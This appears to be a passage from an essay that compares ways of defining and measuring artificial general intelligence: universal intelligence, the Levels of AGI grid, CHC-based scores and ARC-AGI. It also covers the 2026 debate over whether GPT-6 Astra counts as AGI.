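That seems a good answer to the complaint about computability. The choice of reference machine is a harder problem. On a computer with chess built in as a basic instruction, chess might take 3 bits and the guessing game 10. Deep Blue would then score 0.125 and the learner about 0.0008, reversing the ranking although neither program had changed. Legg and Hutter knew this could happen. They relied on a theorem that switching machines changes complexities by no more than a fixed number of bits, and they expected the ranking of highly intelligent agents to be much the same across simple machines. But each extra bit of complexity halves a task's weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

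*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can distort the measure. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that favours an environment with a trap in it. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent being tested acts exactly as the chosen agent would, but gives no further reward after the first deviation. If the chosen agent does nothing, the measure ranks doing nothing as very nearly the most intelligent policy. Other reference machines put AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, close to the bottom. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

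Leike and Hutter accept that these machines are unnatural, but a defender who wants to exclude them as contrived would need to say what makes a machine natural, and nobody has managed to. One attempt weighted machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but it failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Researchers could instead require that a candidate be easy to translate into some trusted machine, but they would then have to choose that machine.

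The preference for simplicity has critics too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few at or below that level. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

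The scale also has no mark for the human level, which matters for judging whether AGI has arrived. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but did not know how they would do in complex ones. Much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms.

### Levels of AGI

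Sixteen years later Legg helped write a proposal that uses human performance as its starting point. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system's performance and generality separately. Later papers such as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) have summarised the resulting grid, whose examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
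|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing the work through a website |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
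| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | Not yet achieved |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question. A Portuguese translation program is measured against translators, because the average adult speaks no Portuguese. The grid also removes some pointless arguments. Someone who said in 2023 that ChatGPT was AGI and someone who said it wasn't could both accept "Emerging AGI" and then discuss how far it was from the next level.

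The main weakness is in the general column, where a system has to reach the stated percentile on "most" tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks. One system performs at the 99th percentile on 51 of them and is useless at the other 49, while another performs at the 89th percentile on all 100. If "most" means a simple majority, the first system is a Virtuoso AGI (Level 4) and the second is only Competent (Level 2), although nearly anyone would call the second more general. A stricter reading of "most" would demote the first system, but someone would have to choose the cut-off. Someone would also have to choose the tasks, and including more of one kind could change the result.

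Morris and colleagues deliberately left the list of tasks open because they thought nobody could write down everything a general system might do, and any benchmark would have to keep growing. This is a fair defence of the levels as a vocabulary, but it does not settle the disagreement when two laboratories use different lists and assign the same system to different levels. Systems with uneven abilities also fit the two columns badly. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a third column between them for systems that are outstanding in some fields and retain general ability in the rest.

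*Levels of AGI* has a separate scale for autonomy, with six stages: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A tool automates small parts of a task while a person controls the whole. A consultant does substantial work only when asked. At the expert stage, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the AI drives the interaction while a person gives guidance and feedback or does some of the subtasks. An agent works alone. Morris and colleagues thought that more capable systems make the higher stages possible, and they listed the risks of each stage. But an owner can still use a capable model as a tool, and *Defining AI Agents* also reports the view that designers can set autonomy independently of capability. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, made autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Under that definition, the same model could be AGI in one product but not in another where it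 has to ask permission before each step.

### A score borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It lists those abilities using categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which psychologists derived from over a century of test results. The theory puts general intelligence, the g factor, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper's co-authors include Kevin McGrew, a leading exponent of CHC theory, and Gary Marcus, who has since complained about "curated task batteries".

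McGrew's list has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and drew their ten domains from the rest. They say they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. Each domain counts for a tenth of the total.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
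|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Narrow abilities make up each domain. Science, for example, contributes 2 of the 10 points for general knowledge. A model earns one point if it is proficient in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and both points if it is proficient in at least two. The top mark in the American Advanced Placement exam, which roughly the best fifth of candidates achieve, is enough to show proficiency. Models take the common sense tests without a search engine. Both models scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding made-up answers, which testers check with questions such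 as what strategy Napoleon used to win a campaign in South Africa, where he never fought. Both also scored zero for long-term storage, which includes remembering the name of someone the system met yesterday or a grocery list from earlier in the day.

Newer models have since replaced both of these, but their scores show that the method can identify where models improved, which is informative even to readers who don't believe that 100 per cent is AGI. The total more than doubled in two and a half years. Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of the 30 extra points, and memory for new experiences did not improve.

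Suppose a future system gets full marks in nine domains but still scores zero for long-term storage. Its total would be 90 per cent, the same as a system that scores 90 per cent in every domain. But the first system would remember nothing from previous days, so it could not do most jobs without someone to brief it. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example, warn that the total "could be misleading", and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

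One remedy is a mean that penalises gaps. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The ordinary and geometric means belong to one family,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

in which $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, as a fraction of full marks, and the exponent $p$ sets how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. With $p = 1$ it is the ordinary mean, and as $p$ shrinks to 0 it becomes the geometric mean.

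| System | Ordinary mean | $p = 1/2$ | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in all ten domains | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% in nine, 0% in memory storage | 90% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 0% |

The geometric mean reflects the missing memory, but it also hides all the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It is also very sensitive near zero: if the second system in the table scored 1 per cent for memory storage, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 63 per cent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) avoids relying on one exponent by calculating the score for a range of them and measuring the area under the resulting curve, although someone still has to choose the range. The exponent expresses how much a gap matters, which the test results cannot settle. Researchers could choose the exponent whose scores best predict, for example, how well systems perform real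 jobs, but then job performance would be the standard and the ten domains a proxy for it.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter had raised a more basic objection to an earlier plan to give machines human intelligence tests. Such tests assume that the subject can do more than answer common test questions. That assumption is safe for a person, and even for an ape, but a program could be just a collection of tricks for answering those questions and be "next to useless" at anything else. The CHC theory depends on how abilities correlate in people. A child who can multiply large numbers can usually also remember what happened yesterday, but GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics and 0 for memory storage, so machines need not follow the human pattern.

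Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer to this. They specify tasks rather than fixed sets of questions, so testers can rephrase the questions or switch to newer tests when a developer has trained on the old ones. They also watch for what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model with a very large working memory can seem to remember last week's documents by rereading them all each morning. They argue that this takes a lot of computing power and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone could object that people keep diaries too, and that an employer may not care how an assistant remembers as long as it does.

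*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, distinguishes the CHC theory from the test built on it. Psychologists developed the theory for other purposes, not to produce a verdict about AI, but the choice of tests, weights and pass mark is recent and discretionary. The paper also criticises the definition for leaving unclear whether performing when prompted is enough. The pass mark is also higher than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, and that a college degree is not enough, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short.

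They insist that their score does not directly measure economic value, noting that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate name, "Replacement AI", for systems that would make human labour obsolete, including physical work.

### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet objects to treating skill as intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If one person learns a card game in ten rounds and another needs ten thousand, they may end up playing equally well, but few people would call them equally bright. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from the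 old ones. On this account, AGI is a system that learns roughly as efficiently as a person across a similar range of tasks.

Chollet also wrote a formula, and Bennett points out that it descends from Legg and Hutter's. Both measure complexity by the length of the shortest program, so both depend on the choice of machine. Bennett also objects that success depends on the software, the hardware it runs on and the surroundings in which somebody judges the result. The same program might win a reaction game on a fast computer and lose it on a slow one. He thinks it is pointless to make claims about intelligence based on the software alone.

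Researchers mostly use the puzzles that Chollet designed to go with the formula, and rarely calculate the formula itself. The set of puzzles is called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, "before" and "after". In one puzzle, the "after" grid might have yellow in every area that a green line encloses. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the "after" version of a new grid, and one wrong square makes the answer wrong.

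The design follows the definition fairly closely. The puzzles require only ideas that people acquire early in life, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so a solver gains little from knowing many facts. Each rule comes with only a few examples, which leaves little chance to practise. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret so that developers cannot train on them. A second series, in 2025, made the puzzles harder for machines. The third, in 2026, replaced them with small interactive games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal. These choices also partly answer Bennett, because every solver faces the same surroundings and the claim is only about success in them.

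Chollet and his colleagues have nevertheless said that a top score would not prove that a system is AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, took the same position in September 2026 when it declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI despite the model's high scores. This position follows from the definition and doesn't change the standard after the fact. A score measures skill at one family of puzzles, and developers can produce that skill, like any other, by generating millions of practice puzzles or by spending heavily on computation for each answer. The puzzles also test only part of what people can do. Hendrycks and colleagues place ARC-AGI under on-the-spot reasoning, one of their ten domains, so a system could solve every puzzle and still have no long-term memory. A low score is therefore better evidence than a high one, because a machine that can't solve puzzles ordinary people can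 solve lacks something that people have.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The RAND report, which language models drafted and researchers checked, recommends a steady supply of new benchmarks rather than a search for a definitive test.

Even if no single test can prove AGI, Chollet says it will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. This resembles Legg and Hutter's point that a sequence that has passed every test for randomness so far may still contain a pattern nobody has thought to look for. A machine may likewise have a weakness that no test has yet revealed. Chollet's criterion is a sensible research policy, but a lawyer could not use it because it gives no date on which the search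 is over.

### What would give one measure authority

Each of the four methods measures something a buyer or a regulator might reasonably want to know about a machine: reward across many environments, rank among skilled adults, a profile of human abilities, or speed of learning. But they can give different results for the same system. The forgetful system with full marks in nine domains gets a CHC score of 90 per cent or zero, depending on which mean is used. It could well be a Virtuoso on the DeepMind grid if most of the listed tasks take less than a day. It might do well on Chollet's measure by learning a new game faster than any person, but have to learn the game again the next day. Its universal intelligence score depends on the choice of reference machine.

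Thermometers disagreed as well. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that match at the freezing and boiling points of water give different readings in between. But the differences were small, thermodynamics eventually provided a standard independent of both liquids, and governments set up an international body that could adopt it. The AGI measures have no such standard, and no institution can choose one that everyone else would have to accept. The CHC theory is the best-tested theory behind any of them, but it describes how abilities vary among people and doesn't imply that a machine has to be built the same way.

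Two parties can still agree on a measure. A contract could define AGI as a CHC score of at least 90 per cent, with no domain below 50 per cent, as judged by a named assessor on a stated date. AGI would then be a measurable status under that contract, and the forgetful system would not qualify. Anyone outside the contract could use a different measure without being mistaken.

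## The view that AGI has already arrived

People who think AGI has already arrived say existing machines fit the ordinary meaning of "general intelligence", and that sceptics keep asking for something else, such as perfection or profit. They rarely propose a new measure of general intelligence.

### Generality came with language

Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that models such as ChatGPT and Claude were already AGI. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were much faster and more reliable, but ENIAC already had the generality that earlier machines lacked. Agüera y Arcas also complains that people confuse AGI with superintelligence.

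Before language models, engineers decided what a system would do and then collected examples of that task. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections, recommended treatments and did nothing else. A language model can pick up a new task from the user's request, which researchers call in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use the example of asking for "equiantonyms", which they define as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. "Give" and "take" are one such pair. A model doesn't have to be trained on equiantonyms, so users aren't limited to a fixed list of tasks. They claim that the models are competent at nearly any information task that people can do, describe in words and score.

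Agüera y Arcas told Musser in September 2026 that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains much broader abilities. To predict the next word of a text well, a model has to learn much about the world the text describes. But some people who lose their speech through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

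Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig admitted that the 2023 models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They answered that a model without any flaws, including those people share, would be a superintelligence. That is true, but critics were mostly asking for less, such as a model that never invents court cases, which a law clerk can manage without being superintelligent.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguish two kinds of criticism. Some critics say that a system must be built in a certain way to count as AGI, for example with explicit logical symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject this because they think a good enough test should settle the matter, and if it doesn't, researchers should improve the test. Other critics predict that a certain design will never work, and a system of that design that passed a good test would prove them wrong. Marcus (2023) was not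 persuaded. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, he discussed the essay alongside Sam Altman's announcement, perhaps a joke, that AGI "has been achieved internally", which Altman took back within hours.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim is more modest than their title suggests. They treat general intelligence as something to score on many dimensions rather than as a yes-or-no property. They distinguish systems whose tasks engineers fix in advance from systems whose tasks users can make up. A system of the second kind can count as general even if it does most of its tasks badly, so their claim fits the "Emerging AGI" rating that Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same year.

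### The evidence people accept for one another

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another. The four researchers, at the University of California San Diego, work on philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science.

Chen and colleagues say general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They argue that it can't require perfection, because experts make mistakes in their own fields, or mastery of everything, because no person has that. They see no reason why it must work the way a human brain does. It also need not exceed human ability, which would be superintelligence.

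Chen and colleagues then consider tiers of increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at their university found that judges in a Turing test took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues think the best large language models (LLMs) have reached both tiers. They argue that the top tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, cannot be a condition of general intelligence because few people have achieved it. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

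They answer several objections by pointing to people or animals with similar limits:

- Models make things up, but people have false memories and biases.
- Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.
- Models lack some human abilities, but humans can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

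They also reject demands for profitability and perfect reliability, which they think industry leaders have confused with intelligence.

This is a strong argument against anyone who holds machines to a standard that most people would fail, but it is less convincing about memory. Some people with brain damage can't form lasting new memories, and nobody concludes that they have lost their general intelligence, so Chen and colleagues could add them to the list. But few such people could do a demanding job without help. The comparison therefore works if AGI is a property of minds, but not if it means outperforming people at most valuable work, as it does in OpenAI's Charter.

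The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Someone can accept that a model shows flexible competence and still deny that it is the AGI that investors, governments and OpenAI's founders had in mind.

### What a test score proves

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* that the claim depends on a changed definition. Their history of the definition has the weaknesses described above, but their argument about evidence is better. A developer can train a model on thousands of questions like those on a test, so a pass is weaker evidence of wider ability for a model than for a person. Legg and Hutter made a similar objection to giving machines human tests.

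A graduate and a model might each answer 90 of 100 exam questions correctly. If a law firm then gave them 100 unfamiliar problems from its own files, the graduate might solve 80 and the model 50. Their equal exam scores would not justify predicting equal performance on the firm's problems. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had themselves conceded that the models of 2023 could pass law and medical exams but were not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors.

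Quattrociocchi and colleagues give several examples. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. In medical studies, models stayed accurate when researchers removed key information, which suggests they had not relied on it, but became unstable after small changes to the cases. In another experiment, people and models often agreed on how to classify the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently withheld judgment, while models gave confident answers even if the prompt stressed the uncertainty.

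They conclude that observers must look at the process behind an answer as well as the answer. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds succeeded with photographs they had never seen. Nobody thinks this shows that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. But the limits of the pigeons, the medical models and the news raters all show up in behaviour once someone runs a harder test. The examples show that existing tests were too easy, but they don't prove that no test could be enough. Knowing the process still helps predict what a system will do where nobody has tested it, though Bergen admits that nobody has a detailed account of how language models' abilities emerged.

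Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite analyses from 2023 to show that AI can do only a small part of most jobs, but developers have replaced that year's systems several times since. They also cite an estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Slow adoption by firms could keep that figure low no matter how intelligent the machines were.

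The people who say AGI has arrived have shown that "general" fairly describes a language model, and that a machine can be general without being infallible. They have not shown that a model's exam results predict its performance elsewhere as well as a person's do. The best way to find out is to test models on new problems that their developers could not have trained them on, and in September 2026 a model did extremely well on such a test.

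### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Similar claims preceded the September announcements. In March 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "we've achieved AGI", as Fortune (2026) reported. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Around the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived.

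OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters that people might one day look back on it as the model that marked AGI's arrival, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, but said "for me personally, I do think we're there". He also called AGI a "mission concept". OpenAI's launch page, however, does not declare that Astra is AGI, as Goldstuck pointed out in *AI is now superior to humans*.

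Three days later, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe had built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips and, in February, had invested $30 billion in it. Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong. He had also said in March that AGI was here, using a definition he did not repeat. On the day of his post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns.

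Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". The AGI Society, the researchers' own association, found no definition, test or threshold in either Huang's or Brockman's statements (*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). The Next Web says Brockman did use a definition, the Charter's "systems generally smarter than humans". That wording comes from a later OpenAI web page, not from the Charter, and it doesn't name a test.

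### What Astra's results show

The most striking result came from the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software around a model during a test, and 99.9 per cent with the provider's harness. With the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

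The choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning-effort setting. With the provider's harness, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning effort turned off. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. People remember their thoughts between moves, so the provider's harness may give the fairer comparison with a human player. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because all of them face the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not do.

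With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated each level's median from those who finished it. Leaving out the people who gave up makes the median harder to beat. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, whereas TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) puts the average tester at 48 per cent. Both can be true if some people, but not all, solved each game.

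The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines. The result is evidence that a machine can learn something unfamiliar quickly, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues, writing before Astra, had said was still missing. But it does not count everything that went into the learning. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to devour the entire internet first.

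ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, pointing out that its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because of the "general" in its name. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia had recently reached 100 per cent by adding memory and tools to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30 per cent without them. If a near-perfect score were enough, Huang could have announced AGI before Astra came out.

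OpenAI published much less about the AGI definition in its own Charter, which concerns economically valuable work. The company's GDPval benchmark covers tasks from 44 occupations, but Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found no GDPval score in the announcement or the accompanying technical document. According to the newsletter, this proves nothing against Astra, and even a high score would cover single tasks rather than whole jobs done over months. Still, the omission is strange when the company's president is announcing AGI.

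Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares other work-related scores released by OpenAI with the Charter. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating workflows with several steps. These are clear improvements, but we can't tell whether Astra outperforms people unless people do the same tasks under the same conditions.

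### Tests passed, failed and never run

Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed over the years. The society separated direct results for Astra from results for earlier models, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. Its table also distinguishes missing results from failures. The society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra is AGI.

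| Test | Result for Astra | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | 99.9% | Passed, though ARC Prize does not accept this as proof of AGI |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7% | Below what ARC Prize expects of an AGI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 97.6% | Near the maximum, but no score counts as AGI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | No score counts as AGI |
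| Turing test | Evidence from earlier GPT models only | No direct result |
| Lovelace test, making something the designers can't explain | Evidence from earlier GPT models only | No direct result |
| GDPval | None in the launch material | OpenAI may have run it without publishing |
| Wozniak's coffee test | None in the launch material | Apparently never run |

The Society's caution about earlier models applies to other models too. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra helped to formalise and verify it. If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but weaker evidence of what Astra can do. The achievements of several systems could be combined to support a claim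 that "AI" has reached AGI, but not a claim that one particular model has.

Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, set out a bet they made in late 2024. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage has to be about 91 per cent sure of winning for the bet to be worth taking on money alone. The AGI Society reports that both men regard eight successes as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

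When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). He also said it would be good to see whether Astra could make progress on them, so he was not reporting that Astra had tried and failed.

The list is also harder than it looks. A reader who commented on the bet by Marcus and Brundage objected that three of the tasks demand work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel prize. A system must complete eight of the ten tasks, so it has to manage at least one of those three. Almost everyone alive would fail, and Chen and colleagues would presumably say that Marcus is asking for their top tier. He took the criteria from two of his own essays, which covered AGI and intelligence "on par with leading humans", a much higher standard.

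In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses independent critics, including Marcus, of repeatedly moving AGI further away. Its analysts call Astra an early form of competent AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools. But they admit that it retains what it learns for only one session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. The Charter of OpenAI, Astra's maker, requires "highly autonomous systems", so Astra can count as AGI for Forrester and still fall short of OpenAI's definition.

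## The view that AGI is a direction with no finish line

At the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra, a reporter asked Greg Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Frederic Lardinois reported the exchange for The New Stack, and Siegler quotes his account in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

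Sam Altman had been saying similar things for more than a year. In June 2025 he told a conference that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", because different people, and often even the same person, define it differently, according to AI Magazine (2025). In August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" (also reported by Newsio). A few days before Astra came out, he called AGI "very poorly defined" at best and said he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

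OpenAI raised money for years on the promise of AGI, and its leaders became relaxed about the definition just as people began to ask whether they had met it. That timing invites cynicism, but people with no model to sell have reached a similar conclusion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for it in 2025 in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They cite the writer Jasmine Sun, who collected more than twenty definitions of AGI and related ideas and decided that AGI is better seen as an aspiration than as a technical milestone.

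### What a goal needs in order to guide work

A researcher can work toward more general machines without defining the final system. When choosing between two projects, the researcher has to judge which would lead to a more general system, and a definition of the final one wouldn't help much with that. Similarly, someone who wants to speak fluent French can choose between an evening class and a phrasebook without knowing where fluency begins. She only needs to know which will improve her French more.

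There is also no obvious reason to stop at the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", just as aircraft designers had no reason to stop at the speed of the fastest bird. Human ability probably depends in part on how much energy the body can spare for the brain and how large a head can be at birth, and neither constraint applies to a data centre.

Altman also said at the same conference that whether people declare "AGI victory" in 2026 or 2028 matters far less than the "one long, beautiful, shockingly smooth exponential" of progress, AI Magazine reported. If progress is that smooth, AI will be almost the same the day before any chosen date as the day after. He also thought most people would have called the ChatGPT of 2025 AGI if they had seen it a few years earlier. If he is right, people expect more as AI improves, so any threshold for AGI based on what impresses them will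 keep rising.

This is a good argument, but it depends on people agreeing about what counts as progress. François Chollet would count it as progress if a program learned an unfamiliar game in ten tries, even if no employer could use it. Under OpenAI's Charter, a program that can't learn anything new still represents progress if it prepares tax returns better than an accountant. Researchers could ignore this difference while machines were bad at both learning new tasks and doing useful work.

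### Why nobody draws the line

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, has compared the pursuit of AGI with driving towards the Bay Area. Nobody can say exactly where the Bay Area begins, but a driver leaving Los Angeles doesn't need to know. The routes to San Jose, Oakland and Santa Rosa are the same for the first 250 miles or so. After that, the road to San Jose turns off well before the road to Oakland, and passengers who agreed on "the Bay Area" may find they had different towns in mind.

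"AGI" is a vague term in the same way that "Bay Area" is. Oakland is clearly in the Bay Area and Los Angeles clearly isn't, but people disagree about some places in between. If a model that can do 70 per cent of office tasks isn't AGI, it is hard to believe that one more percentage point would make it AGI, and the same goes for each point after that. Yet a model that could do all office tasks might well qualify.

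People can deal with vagueness alone fairly easily by agreeing on a cutoff. Regional planners count nine counties as the Bay Area, and two companies could likewise pick a test score that counts as AGI. Musser writes that the only reason anyone would draw a precise line for AGI is that "they have decided enough is enough".

Uneven abilities are a bigger problem, because whether an AI system is at the human level depends on the task. A car is in one place at a time, so anyone can say whether it has arrived once the planners have listed their counties. But Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester in the ARC-AGI-3 games, while Goertzel, who has been using it, told Musser that it lacks a creative spark.

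Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains an argument over o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen said he knew AGI when he saw it and had now seen it. Others thought the improvement was marginal. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the two sides were thinking about different kinds of work, and that the gap between general ability and a useful product is much wider for some kinds than for others. Their example was booking a trip, which is trivial for a person, though nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for it. OpenAI has since shown Astra booking a tennis court in a demonstration video, but on the day of the launch Siegler was still complaining that his computer couldn't get his mother home from the airport.

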